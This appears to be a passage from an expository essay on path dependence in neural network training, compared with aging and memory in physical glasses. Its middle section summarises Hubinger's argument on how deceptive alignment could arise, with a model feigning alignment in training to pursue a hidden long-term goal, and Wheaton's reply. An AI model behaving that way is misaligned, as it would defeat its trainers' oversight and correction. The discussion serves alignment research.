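Here $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. On the input (1, −1), the second model's output falls from 1 towards 0, and eventually nobody could tell which model had the extra task. History therefore determines the outcome only until training has run long enough for the landscape to determine it, and the dispute becomes one about time scales. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference between the models halves about every 23,000 steps. A fine-tuning stage of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would remove only about 0.1% of it.

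Some penalties preserve history instead of erasing it. In their survey of training memory, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis mention L2-SP, which pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero, and elastic weight consolidation, which resists movement in directions that mattered for earlier tasks. With L2-SP, the run that starts its final task at (1, 0) stays there for good. The final objective now contains a record of the earlier training, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two decided the outcome. In nonlinear networks, the loss can have several separate minima even with ordinary weight decay, and the decay may then move each run to the bottom of the basin it is already in.

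The best-known example of a network abandoning its early solution also seems to need weight decay. In grokking, a network learning arithmetic first memorizes its examples and much later switches to an exact method. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) cites this as evidence that early training makes little difference to the end result. A listener pointed out that the switch doesn't happen without weight decay. Hubinger agreed that weight decay was mostly responsible, and added that without it the remaining gradient may be too small to change anything. Under either explanation, a network without weight decay would keep its memorized solution, so grokking is evidence of low path dependence only for training runs that include something that erodes early solutions and last long enough for it to work.

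### Why order matters

So far the earlier task has been extra data that one model saw and the other didn't. A stronger claim is that the same data in a different order give a different model. The cause is that training updates don't commute: a step on batch A followed by a step on batch B ends at a slightly different point from B followed by A. The first step moves the weights to a place where the second batch has a slightly different gradient. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the gap is about

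$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B)$$

where $g_A$ is the gradient on batch A, and $H_A$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Because the learning rate $\eta$ enters as a square, swapping one pair of batches hardly matters. Over a long run, the gaps can fade if every route leads into the same valley, or grow if a small push is enough to send training into a different one.

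Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, measured the first few steps of this process in image classifiers with five architectures. They made two copies of a partly trained network and trained both for up to six steps on the same images, but with different distortions, such as altered colours for one copy and blurring for the other. Then they trained both copies on an identical second batch for the same number of steps. This shared training made the copies' predictions on 2,000 other images less alike in 35 of 50 setups and more alike in 12. When the researchers cleared the optimizer's memory before the second batch, the counts changed to 22 and 25. They also compared A-then-B with B-then-A and found that the gap in predictions grew with the number of steps.

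The paper's summary describes the effect as collapsing after a reset, which slightly overstates the result. The copies still grew apart in 22 of the fifty setups, though the fifty include controls with tiny steps and no momentum, where the effect was close to zero. The experiment shows that order matters over a dozen steps and that the optimizer's memory causes a good part of the effect. It doesn't show whether such differences last, and it didn't measure dispositions.

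A commenter on Hubinger's talk objected that having many equally good minima isn't enough to make the order of training matter. If every step lowers the loss on all the training data, and training never moves between points of equal loss, then the same data always produce the same updates, and only different data can produce a different model. The objection is correct under these assumptions, but training in stages breaks the first one because each stage lowers the loss only on its own data.

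Adding a third task to the two-weight model shows the consequence. Task A has the input (1, 0), task B has (1, 1) and task C has (1, 2), and the right answer to all three is 1. Only the weights (1, 0) solve all three tasks, so the combined landscape has a single minimum. Both runs start from the weights (0, 0) and end with task C, and each stage runs until its loss is zero.

| Order | After the first stage | After the second | After C | Output on (1, −1) |
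|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B, A, C | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.7 |

Both models have the same data, the same last stage, and zero loss on that stage, yet they behave differently. Behavior can therefore depend on training order even when the combined loss landscape doesn't have many minima, as long as the last stage's landscape does and training doesn't return to the earlier tasks.

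Going back to earlier stages weakens the effect. If the second run repeats its three stages, its output on (1, −1) rises to 0.91, and another repeat raises it to 0.973. Evron and colleagues prove a similar result for any set of linear tasks that share a solution. If training cycles through the tasks or picks them at random, the average loss on past tasks falls towards zero. If each task appears only once, the final model can lose almost everything it learned from the earlier ones. This gives the landscape side considerable support when training repeatedly shuffles one dataset, but a language model usually goes through each training stage only once.

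Even with repetition, the weights can take far longer to converge than the loss. For two tasks whose directions differ by one degree, the bounds from Evron and colleagues imply that after 100 alternating stages, the average loss on the two tasks is below 0.002, where the worst possible value is 1. The squared distance from the shared solution can still be 97% of its starting value. Low loss on everything a model was trained on is therefore poor evidence that its history no longer matters.

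### Features that get there first

In real networks, internal features learned in one stage, such as a detector for a colour or a grammatical pattern, carry over to the next. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that a feature learned early can "kill gradients" for its rivals. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right answer, and the gradient this loss sends back through the network is proportional to $1-p$. An untrained network choosing between two answers has $p = 0.5$. Once some feature has raised $p$ to 0.99, any rival feature gets only a fiftieth of the original gradient. By then it is too late for the rival, even if it is just as good, or better on new data. In the two-weight model, the second weight is in this position once the first has reached 1.

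In an example from Hubinger's talk, a network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and could do so by colour or by shape. Hubinger says that when a later test swaps the colours, networks always turn out to have used colour. One explanation is that the network learns colour first and then has no errors left for shape to correct. Hubinger's explanation is that colour is simpler. If the simple feature is also learned faster, both theories predict the same result, so an experiment to settle the dispute would need a feature that is simple but slow to learn.

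Hebbar and Hubinger also point to features made of several parts that are useless separately. Suppose the output depends on the product $ab$ of two weights. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$ and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so if both are zero, gradient descent changes neither, even when setting both to 1 would remove all the loss. Whether training finds this solution depends on whether something earlier built one of the parts. Such effects may also contribute to critical learning periods, which are early periods when a disturbance does damage that later training doesn't repair.

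Other mechanisms would make training history matter less. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a case in which two early features look like stable alternatives until a new component develops and destroys both, along with any safety property that depended on them. They wonder whether general-purpose reasoning circuits, which handle more cases with fewer parameters, will develop late and replace many older, narrower ones. A commenter on their post offered some evidence that late developments can be insensitive to what came before. Models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads, circuits that continue repeated patterns, at about the same point in training. This evidence covers only one kind of circuit and doesn't show that new circuits erase old ones.

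### Memory outside the weights

The optimizer's running averages don't hold history for long. At each step, the optimizer multiplies its stored average by a number $\beta$ slightly below 1 and adds part of the new gradient. After $h$ steps, an old gradient's contribution has shrunk by a factor of $\beta^h$. In their survey, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give its half-life as

$$h_{1/2} = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log \beta}$$

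which is about 7 steps at $\beta = 0.9$, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. Even at 0.999, a gradient from 10,000 steps ago contributes about one part in 22,000 of its original strength. Other kinds of stored state can last longer. The shuffled order of the data lasts for one pass through them. Some image-training methods keep a queue of recent examples, which lasts until new ones have pushed the old ones out.

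If an early stage still affects a language model after tens of thousands of later steps, the effect must lie almost entirely in the weights, unless the developers deliberately kept something else, such as a copy of the old model or some of its data. The optimizer can still be the original cause, because momentum can move the weights somewhere new and they can stay there after it fades. Resetting the optimizer between stages therefore clears the information it stored from earlier training but doesn't undo the changes it has already made to the weights.

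To find out which carrier is responsible, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose saving the complete state of a run and continuing it in two copies that differ in one respect. For example, one copy keeps its momentum and the other has its momentum reset to zero. Both copies see the same batches in the same order for the next one or two half-lives, then train to the end under the same rules. According to the survey, researchers seldom make such controlled comparisons. More often they change the optimizer and the data order together and report a single gain in accuracy.

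### Deceptive alignment by two routes

Hubinger's talk applies this to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Its training loss can match an honest model's exactly. Hubinger assumes that training has become so demanding that a model can succeed only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Three kinds of model then get a perfect score. An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the trainers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal and does what the trainers want in order to get through training.

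If path dependence is high, the question is which of the three training reaches most easily. Hubinger starts from a model that has picked up proxies, rough stand-ins for the intended goal. The example is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. From there, Hubinger describes one likely route to each outcome:

- **Internal alignment.** Training perfects the proxies before the model understands that it is in training. Hubinger finds this unlikely, because each further improvement of a proxy gains less, and most early progress comes from learning about the world.
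- **Corrigible alignment.** The model learns about the world and its own training first. Gradient descent then replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what the trainers want. The pointer has to be exact, which takes many small corrections. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the wrong one if it sees a human first.
- **Deceptive alignment.** The model again learns about its training first. Gradient descent then stretches an existing proxy into a long-term goal, such as collecting coins for ever. The model can already plan, and it works out that behaving well for now is the best way to get coins later.

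Hubinger considers the deceptive route the most likely because it takes only a small change and brings the largest immediate improvement. Training also can't easily undo deception, because a deceptive model behaves perfectly in training whatever its long-term goal is, so the gradient no longer acts on the goal. Hubinger makes an exception for regularization techniques such as weight decay. The two weights at (1, 0) are in the same situation, with zero loss and values set by an accident of history.

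If path dependence is low, only the properties of the finished models affect which one training produces. Hubinger assumes that the internally aligned, corrigible and deceptive models all need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how much it takes to specify their goals. The internally aligned model has to contain the trainers' whole complicated goal, and the corrigible model needs an exact pointer to it. The deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, so a bias towards simplicity favours deception. A bias towards fast computation would make deception less likely, since a deceptive model has to keep working out that it should pretend to be aligned. But Hubinger doubts that developers would accept such a bias, because it favours small models that generalize badly.

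Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but expected deception either way. In the comments, Hubinger put the probability that deception would eventually appear at about 70% if developers kept scaling up language modelling without limit, and about 90% for reinforcement learning in complex environments. Hubinger asked readers not to take these figures too seriously.

Path dependence still affects the remedy. If path dependence is high, it is best to correct a model while it has only crude proxies. Waiting until the model is deceptive would be much worse, because training it on the cases where it was caught might only make it more careful, which is a smaller change than giving it a new goal.

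The weakest step is the claim that the deceptive route is short. One commenter argued that a model can't acquire a long-term goal until it can represent and plan for the long term, which may take a lot of training. The same commenter questioned the comparison with corrigible alignment, because a deceptive model also has to represent what its trainers want in order to imitate a corrigible one. If the model's goals use the same internal concepts as that representation, then pointing the goals at it might be as easy as making a proxy goal long-term, or easier. This objection applies to the simplicity argument too, because a short pointer adds little complexity. Hubinger also considers only one route to each outcome, and says that a proper analysis would add up all of them.

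### Wheaton's reply

David Wheaton accepts that order matters and argues that the likely order makes deception improbable. Wheaton puts the chance of deception at under 1% for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) if developers build it by pretraining followed by human feedback. Wheaton argues that deception requires four things: the model must pursue goals, those goals must extend beyond the current training episode, the model must understand what its trainers want, and it must know that it is in training and that its actions affect how training changes it.

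Pretraining supplies the third of these early, since a model that predicts human text learns what following instructions and behaving ethically involve. Wheaton thinks pretraining is unlikely to supply long-term goals or awareness of being in training. Each helps deception only if the other is already present, so the gradient doesn't favour either one for its help with deception, which is the same difficulty as with the product $ab$. Fine-tuning then begins with a model that already has the right concept and no competing goal, so it only has to connect the model's behaviour to that concept. If the concept is slightly wrong, the model can't exploit the error, because it hasn't learned that its goal differs from the trainers'. Its mistakes lower its reward, and training corrects them. Even if the model first acquires a bad short-term goal, training has time to fix it before it becomes long-term,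 because a model whose goal doesn't extend to later episodes has no reason to hide anything.

The argument about the gradient is strong against the idea that the ingredients of deception develop because they enable deception, but either ingredient could develop for another reason. Hubinger expected models to learn about their situation because it helps them act in the world and answer questions about machine learning. A later commenter on the talk thought that recent work on models recognizing when they are being tested seems to support this. Developers may also train agents on long tasks because long tasks are useful. Wheaton expects them to, but argues that they will start with short tasks, so the understanding of what people want will still come first.

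A model can also understand a goal without having it. Wheaton's argument requires fine-tuning to connect the model to the right concept before any rival goal takes hold, and it requires training data that distinguish the two. If a proxy such as pleasing the evaluator fits the fine-tuning data equally well, having the right concept early won't prevent the model from learning the proxy. Wheaton answers that no proxy is likely to fit perfectly across diverse training tasks, and treats models that simply pursue reward as a separate danger. One critic questioned the focus on fine-tuning, arguing that a model that is deceptive after fine-tuning was probably already deceptive after pretraining. The critic's reasoning was that moving from predicting text in general to predicting the fine-tuning text is a much smaller change than moving from honest prediction to scheming.

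Wheaton's case also depends more on training history than Hubinger's does. It is reassuring only if a good goal acquired early survives the later stages of training, including those that give the model long horizons and a fuller understanding of its own training. If late training replaces early circuits, the order of acquisition offers little protection, and Hubinger's simplicity argument is unaffected. Researchers could use saved checkpoints to test both the order of acquisition and whether it matters. They would need to measure when a model first understands its trainers' aims, when it first acts on goals that extend beyond a single episode, and whether reversing that order changes how the finished model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

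## Aging and memory in physical glasses

Physicists have faced a similar question about glass. When a liquid cools fast enough, its molecules stop rearranging before they reach the arrangement that the final temperature favours. The cooling rate does not change the energy of any given arrangement, so it does not change the energy landscape, the counterpart of the loss landscape. It may still affect which arrangement the molecules get stuck in.

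### Equilibrium and quenches

A system at a fixed temperature usually settles into equilibrium. It keeps moving from state to state, but the probability of finding it in a state $s$ depends only on the energy $E(s)$ of that state and on the temperature $T$, here in units of energy:

$$P(s) \propto e^{-E(s)/T}$$

This formula has no term for the past. If one cup of water has warmed to 20 °C and another has cooled to 20 °C, you can't tell which is which by measuring them.

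A quench is a sudden drop in temperature, after which the system relaxes towards equilibrium at the new temperature but may never reach it. Biroli's *A Crash Course on Aging* illustrates this with an ordinary magnet, whose atoms have spins that point up or down and have less energy when they match their neighbours. Below a critical temperature, most spins in equilibrium point the same way. But neither direction is favoured, so after a quench some regions turn up and others down. These regions grow only as the walls between them move, and their typical width increases with the square root of time. The longest relaxation time grows with the number of spins $N$ as $e^{KN^{2/3}}$, where $K$ is a constant, so a magnet of everyday size would practically never reach equilibrium.

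In a spin glass, such as silver with a little manganese in it, some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point in the same direction and others when they point in opposite directions, and no arrangement minimizes the energy of every pair. Biroli shows measurements on a sample that becomes glassy at 10.4 kelvin. The experimenters cooled it to 9 kelvin in a weak magnetic field, waited for a time $t_w$, switched off the field and recorded how the sample's magnetization decayed. The longer they had waited, the more slowly it decayed, although the temperature and the material were the same each time. This slowing of a system's dynamics as the time since cooling increases is called aging.

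### Two-time correlations

The energy of an aging system can look almost constant while its spins are still rearranging. To see the rearrangement, physicists compare the system at two times, the waiting time $t_w$ and a moment $t$ later:

$$C(t_w+t,\,t_w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(t_w)\,s_i(t_w+t)$$

Here $s_i$ is the value of spin $i$, +1 for up and −1 for down. The correlation $C$ is 1 if no spin has changed and about 0 if the two configurations are unrelated. In equilibrium, $C$ depends only on $t$, not on when the measurement starts.

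After a quench, the correlation in a glass typically falls in two steps. It first drops quickly to a plateau as the spins fluctuate around a temporary arrangement, and this drop hardly depends on $t_w$. It falls again much later, when the arrangement changes, and this second fall is more delayed in an older system. In the simplest cases its timing depends only on the ratio $t/t_w$, so a system that is ten times older takes ten times as long to change by the same amount. Biroli's approximate solution for the ordinary magnet has this form. The correlation is about 92% of its plateau value after a further time equal to the system's age, and 44% after nine times that age.

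Some studies instead use the mean-square displacement, the average squared change in the variables between the two times. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) plots it for a standard glass model in which the squares of the variables always average 1. In that model the displacement equals $2(1-C)$, so it rises as the correlation $C$ falls.

### Bouchaud's trap model

The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud proposed a model in 1992 that reduces aging to a few lines of mathematics. The landscape consists of many separate traps. The system sits in one until a random thermal kick frees it, and then lands in another trap chosen at random. The depths $E$ follow an exponential distribution, so deep traps are rare:

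$$\rho(E) = \frac{1}{T_g}\,e^{-E/T_g}$$

The constant $T_g$ is the glass temperature. *Anomalous diffusion, Localization, Aging and Sub-aging effects in trap models* gives a reason for choosing an exponential distribution of trap depths: the extremes of many random quantities often have an exponential tail, and the deepest traps are extremes of this kind.

The typical time to escape from a trap of depth $E$ is

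$$\tau = \tau_0\,e^{E/T}$$

where $\tau_0$ is a very short time set by the motion of the atoms. A trap's escape time is longer than $s$ if its depth is more than $T\log(s/\tau_0)$. Putting this depth into the exponential distribution gives the proportion of such traps:

$$P(\tau > s) = \left(\frac{\tau_0}{s}\right)^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{T}{T_g}$$

At half the glass temperature, $\mu = 1/2$, so one trap in a hundred has an escape time above $10^4\,\tau_0$ and one in a thousand has an escape time above $10^6\,\tau_0$. The second group is ten times rarer, but its escape times are a hundred times longer, so it adds more to the average. Still rarer traps add even more, and the mean escape time is infinite. The mean is also infinite at every other temperature up to and including $T_g$. Above $T_g$ it is finite and the system reaches equilibrium.

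An infinite mean trapping time produces aging because, even after many jumps, the longest stay so far is comparable to the total time elapsed. At time $t_w$, the system is probably in a trap with an escape time of about $t_w$. The system slows down because it has had time to find deeper traps, though the traps themselves never change.

For $\mu = 1/2$, the chance that the system stays in the same trap for a further time $t$ is

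$$\Pi(t_w+t,\,t_w) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{t_w}{t_w+t}}$$

At $t = t_w$ the square root is $\sqrt{1/2}$, its arcsine is $\pi/4$, and the chance is one half for any system whose age is much greater than $\tau_0$. The chance is two thirds at $t = t_w/3$, one third at $t = 3t_w$, and 6% at $t = 99t_w$. *The arcsine law as a universal aging scheme for trap models* derives laws of this type for a wide class of trap models, and *Scaling limits of the Bouchaud and Dean trap model on Parisi's tree* (2025) obtains a similar dependence on $t/t_w$ when the traps form a hierarchy.

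The trap a system jumps to doesn't depend on the one it left, so each jump erases the effect of its history. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations and effective temperatures in simple non-mean field systems* uses this to calculate the model's behaviour, treating a system that has just jumped as if it were starting again from time zero. Two systems that start in different traps therefore have the same probabilities of future behaviour once both have jumped.

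### The spherical p-spin model

The trap model gets its slowness from barriers, but a system can also age without crossing any. The standard example is the spherical p-spin model, in which $p$ is the number of variables in each interaction. For $p = 3$ the energy is

$$E = -\sum_{i<j<k} J_{ijk}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,\sigma_k, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2 = N$$

The variables $\sigma_i$ can take any values that satisfy the second equation, so each state is a point on a sphere in $N$ dimensions. The couplings $J_{ijk}$ are random numbers with mean zero and variance $3/N^2$, and they stay fixed while the variables move. The system moves downhill in energy, with random kicks whose strength depends on the temperature. At zero temperature there are no kicks, so the motion is gradient descent. A very large system reaches equilibrium only above a dynamical transition at about $T = 0.612$.

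In 1993 Cugliandolo and Kurchan, in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, worked out what such a system does at long times. They took $N$ to be infinite from the outset, which rules out crossing the model's high barriers, because those grow with $N$. They found that the energy stalls at a threshold above the minimum. After a quench to zero temperature, the threshold energy per variable is

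$$E_{\text{th}} = -\sqrt{\frac{2(p-1)}{p}}$$

or −1.155 for $p = 3$. Formulas in Folena and Zamponi (2023), *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses*, put the lowest possible energy at about −1.172, so the system stops about 1.5% short. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (2023) later proved the threshold prediction in the limit of low temperature.

The threshold is where the ways down run out. Above it, almost every point with zero gradient is a saddle, from which some directions lead downhill. Below it, almost every such point is a minimum behind high barriers. Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAMITE*, give a short argument for how the system slows as it approaches. At an energy $\epsilon$ above the threshold, the fraction of downhill directions is proportional to $\epsilon^{3/2}$. The time needed to make further progress is inversely proportional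 to that fraction, so the excess energy shrinks as

$$\epsilon \propto t^{-2/3}$$

Reducing the excess to a tenth of its value therefore takes about 32 times as long. The numerical solution for $p = 3$ gives the same exponent.

The system doesn't freeze at the threshold. Many directions there are almost flat, and it drifts along them ever more slowly. In Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution, the correlation between a late time $t$ and an earlier time $t'$ falls from its plateau value $q$ as

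$$C(t,t') = q\left(\frac{t'}{t}\right)^{\nu}$$

with an exponent $\nu$ between 0 and 1. If you choose any past configuration and wait long enough, the correlation with it falls to zero.

The threshold is also the same for every starting state that cooling can produce in a reasonable time. A starting state in equilibrium below the transition temperature would lie in a deep minimum and stay there, but reaching one takes a time that grows exponentially with $N$. Folena and Zamponi point out that one can therefore find the final region from the geometry of the landscape, without following the dynamics. Among physical models of glass, this one most clearly supports the idea that the landscape determines the outcome.

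### Aging without lasting memory

Aging means that a system's behaviour depends on how long ago it was quenched. A system can age without staying close to its starting configuration, so any comparison between glasses and neural networks has to treat these as separate properties.

Physicists describe the difference in terms of ergodicity. A system is ergodic if, over a long time, it visits each state as often as the equilibrium formula requires. An aging system isn't ergodic in practice, because it never reaches equilibrium, but this can happen in two ways:

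$$\text{weak ergodicity breaking:}\quad \lim_{t\to\infty} C(t_w+t,\,t_w) = 0 \ \text{ for every } t_w$$

$$\text{strong ergodicity breaking:}\quad \lim_{t\to\infty} C(t_w+t,\,t_w) > 0$$

A system with weak ergodicity breaking keeps wandering and eventually loses all resemblance to any earlier configuration, while one with strong ergodicity breaking stays in a limited region and always retains some resemblance. The trap model and the p-spin model both age with only weak ergodicity breaking, so an aging curve is not evidence that the starting point affects where the system ends up.

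Lasting memory also doesn't require aging. A ball that rolls into one of two valleys and stops will always show which side it started on, but its behaviour doesn't change with age. *Slow dynamics and aging in spin-glasses* describes ordinary ergodicity breaking similarly, as a system quickly reaching equilibrium within one restricted part of its possible states.

The definitions concern infinite time, and correlations with the past can take very long to decay. In the trap model at $\mu = 1/2$, the chance that a one-hour-old system hasn't left its current trap falls below 1% only after about 4,050 more hours, or more than five months. An experiment that ended after a day would show a strong correlation with the past even though the breaking is weak.

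### Models that keep a memory of their start

For more than two decades, many physicists assumed the 1993 picture applied to a wide class of glass models. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, tested it on a mixed model, whose energy combines three-variable and four-variable interactions. They started the system in equilibrium at various temperatures, all but a few above the model's dynamical transition at 0.805, then quenched it to zero temperature. When the starting temperature was high, the energy approached the threshold, as expected. When it was lower, the energy fell below the threshold to a final value that depended on the starting temperature. In the pure three-spin model, no starting temperature above the transition had this effect.

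This is possible because the two models have different landscapes. The system tends to end in marginal states, which are minima with some almost flat directions. These states all have the same energy in the pure model but span a range of energies in the mixed model, so different starts can lead to marginal states with different energies. Folena and colleagues could follow the dynamics only to times of about 2,500, in units of the model's microscopic time. The estimate that memory sets in at a starting temperature of 0.91 comes from an approximate argument.

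*Strong ergodicity breaking in dynamical mean-field equations for mixed p-spin glasses* (Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2025) uses better numerical methods to extend these calculations to times of about a million in the same model, starting just above the transition. The correlation with the initial state levelled off at 0.658, but only after a time of about 10,000. The energy had almost settled after about 100, so the energy alone would not have shown that the configuration was still changing. The system also stayed more strongly correlated with its configurations from later times, which means that it ages inside a region that shrinks over time.

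*Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics* (Lang, Sachdev and Diehl, 2025) identifies the temperature at which the memory begins. For an equal mixture of three-spin and four-spin interactions, it reports a sharp onset at about 0.836, which is 1.038 times the transition temperature and well below the earlier estimate of 0.91. The table shows what happens after a quench to zero temperature.

| Starting temperature, relative to the transition | Does the system age? | Correlation with the start |
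|---|---|---|
| Below 0.991 | No | Stays above zero |
| 0.991 to 1.038 | Yes | Stays above zero |
| Above 1.038 | Yes | Falls to zero |

They found a similar range, with both aging and lasting memory, in every mixed model they examined. The pure models have no such range.

It is less clear whether memory also survives from a completely random start. In *Strong ergodicity breaking in aging of mean field spin glasses*, Bernaschi, Billoire and colleagues (2019) simulated a different model, with up-or-down spins on a random network in which each spin interacts with four others. They quenched it from random configurations to 80% of its critical temperature and ran it for more than $2^{64}$ spin updates in total. The correlation with configurations from as early as step 4 seemed to level off above zero. A very slow, logarithmic decay to zero fitted the data with about ten times the squared error,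 but the researchers couldn't completely exclude it.

Folena and Zamponi studied random starts in a range of mixed p-spin models and concluded that the memory is either permanent or disappears only at times too long to observe. Lang, Sachdev and Diehl found that hot starts lose all correlation in the mixture of three-spin and four-spin interactions, but Folena and Zamponi thought a very weak effect remained even there.

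In some mixed models, the general 1993 picture predicts a threshold energy lower than that of any configuration, so the system can't reach it. This shows, without long simulations, that the 1993 solution must fail in those models, although it doesn't prove that lasting memory is the reason.

These results also come from mean-field models, which ignore how atoms are arranged in space. Folena and Zamponi note that in simulations of three-dimensional glasses, the correlation with the initial state seems to disappear. Either three-dimensional glasses do forget their initial state, or the remaining memory is too small for the simulations to detect.

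### Rejuvenation, memory and the Kovacs effect

In laboratory experiments, the relevant history is usually a sequence of temperatures. In a typical experiment on a spin glass, researchers cool the sample steadily, pause for some hours at an intermediate temperature, and measure its response to a weak oscillating magnetic field. The response falls during the pause because the sample is aging. When cooling resumes, the response rises back to the level of a sample that never paused. Physicists call this rejuvenation.

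However, if the researchers then warm the sample steadily without pausing, the response dips again near the temperature of the earlier pause. This is called the memory effect. A common explanation is that each new temperature sets off new rearrangements over short distances, while the order that formed over longer distances during the pause stays frozen until the sample warms up again.

This memory is compatible with weak ergodicity breaking, because the experiment lasts hours and the definition concerns infinite time. According to Lang, Citro and colleagues, simulations failed to reproduce the effects for decades, mainly because they were too short. Researchers finally observed both effects in a model spin glass using Janus II, a computer built for such simulations.

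The Kovacs effect, which the polymer physicist A. J. Kovacs described in the 1960s, is a sharper test of whether a single measurement can capture a glass's state. The experimenter quenches a polymer to a low temperature and watches it slowly contract. When its volume reaches the equilibrium value for some higher temperature, the experimenter warms it to that temperature. The polymer then expands to a maximum volume and shrinks back, even though its temperature and volume were already at their equilibrium values.

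This happens because the volume is a sum over many regions that relax at different speeds. At the moment of warming, the fast regions are too dense for the new temperature and the slow ones are not yet dense enough, and the two errors cancel. The fast regions then expand before the slow ones have finished contracting, which produces the hump. A sample that had reached the same volume by equilibrating at the higher temperature would show no hump. The difference between the two samples is a latent trace, since it appears only in how their volumes change afterward. It fades as the slow regions finish relaxing, and heating the polymer well above its glass temperature removes it much sooner.

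## Whether neural network training behaves like a glass

Neural networks age while they learn, as glasses do, but large ones seem to stop aging once they fit their training data. A glass can keep its history because barriers trap it. A large network that has stopped aging may still keep its history because the final loss is flat in many directions, so nothing moves the weights along those directions from where earlier training left them.

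### Matching the terms

The analogy pairs each part of a glass with a part of training:

| Glass | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Energy | Training loss |
| Positions of particles, or spins | Weights |
| Frozen disorder, such as random couplings | Training data |
| Temperature | Randomness of the gradient |
| Hot starting state | Random starting weights |
| Quench | Start of training |

Most of these pairs need only small adjustments. For example, a material's energy grows with its size, but the training loss is an average over the training examples, so *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2025) multiplies the loss by the number of examples to get an energy.

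Temperature is the worst match. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets it from outside. In SGD, the randomness comes from using a batch of $B$ examples instead of the whole dataset. This gives each weight a random error at every step, with variance of about $\eta^2 D/B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $D$ measures how much the gradients of single examples differ. A step advances training by an amount $\eta$, so the noise per unit of training time, which plays the part of temperature, is

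$$T_{\text{eff}} \propto \frac{\eta D}{B}$$

But $D$ depends on the weights, so it changes as the network learns. If the network fits every example exactly under a squared-error loss, each example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears, which acts like cooling. Kerr Winter and Janssen add that SGD's noise is correlated over time, unlike the noise in the standard equations for glasses.

Developers also usually lower the learning rate on a schedule, which resembles cooling. If $D$ stays the same, cutting $\eta$ to a tenth cuts the temperature to a tenth. Each step also covers a tenth as much training time. Even on a flat loss landscape, the network's mean-square displacement per step would therefore be 100 times smaller. Anyone plotting displacement against the number of steps could mistake this slowdown for aging.

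### Four networks and three regimes

Baity-Jesi and colleagues avoided that problem in *Comparing Dynamics* by keeping the learning rate constant. They trained four image classifiers: a toy network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, a small fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network with about 60,000, and ResNet18, a standard design with about 20 million. In most cases, they continued training long after the network classified every training image correctly. They measured the mean-square displacement of the weights between a waiting time $t_w$ and a later time $t_w + t$.

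All four networks went through similar regimes. At first the loss hardly changed, and the displacement depended only on $t$. Then the loss began to fall, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the network aged, meaning that the later the measurement began, the longer the weights took to move a given distance. Once the loss was close to zero, the aging stopped. The displacement curves still differed because the gradient noise was changing, but they nearly coincided when the researchers divided each curve by the noise strength $D(t_w)$ at its start. For moderate $t$, the displacement grew in proportion to time, as it does for a freely diffusing particle.

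The researchers concluded that the networks slowed down because more and more directions became flat, not because they had to cross barriers. The spherical p-spin model also slows down for this reason, but with as many variables as these networks have weights, it would need an exponentially long time to get from its threshold energy to its lowest energy. The networks reached the bottom of their loss in ordinary training. The toy network is further evidence that barriers didn't cause the slowdown, because it aged even though its design resembles one that has been proven to have no barriers when the hidden layer is wide enough.

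The evidence for the final regime is weaker in the bigger networks. ResNet18 didn't train long enough to reach it fully. Deeper versions diffused as expected, but their curves coincided less well. The researchers suspected that this was due to their noise correction, which uses the noise at the start of each measurement even though the noise keeps changing.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues then cut the toy network's hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10. Its loss no longer reached zero and seemed to level off at a higher value. Its displacement curves also looked like those of a glass. Curves for different waiting times coincided at short times, as if the network were moving within a trap, and then rose again, with the rise coming later in older networks. They conjectured that a sharp transition separates an easy phase, where a network has plenty of weights and flat directions dominate, from a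 hard, glassy phase, where it has too few weights.

### Why a second study found no aging in large networks

Kerr Winter and Janssen trained about 10,000 small networks, each with six hidden layers, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They compared overparameterized networks with underparameterized ones, which had too few weights to fit the data, and with regularized ones, which were trained with a penalty on large weights. At low temperature, the underparameterized and regularized networks aged, and the regularized ones aged more strongly. The overparameterized networks didn't age at any temperature. This seems to contradict *Comparing Dynamics*, where networks with plenty of weights aged clearly.

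The difference is probably due to timing. Kerr Winter and Janssen first used SGD to take each network from its random start into a basin of the landscape. They then switched to thermal noise of constant strength and waited at least 20,000 steps before measuring. By that point, an overparameterized network is on a flat region with almost zero loss, which corresponds to the last regime in *Comparing Dynamics*, where aging has also stopped. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the noise, the networks and the measure of movement also differed. But where the two sets of measurements overlap, both show that a large network at the bottom of its landscape doesn't age.

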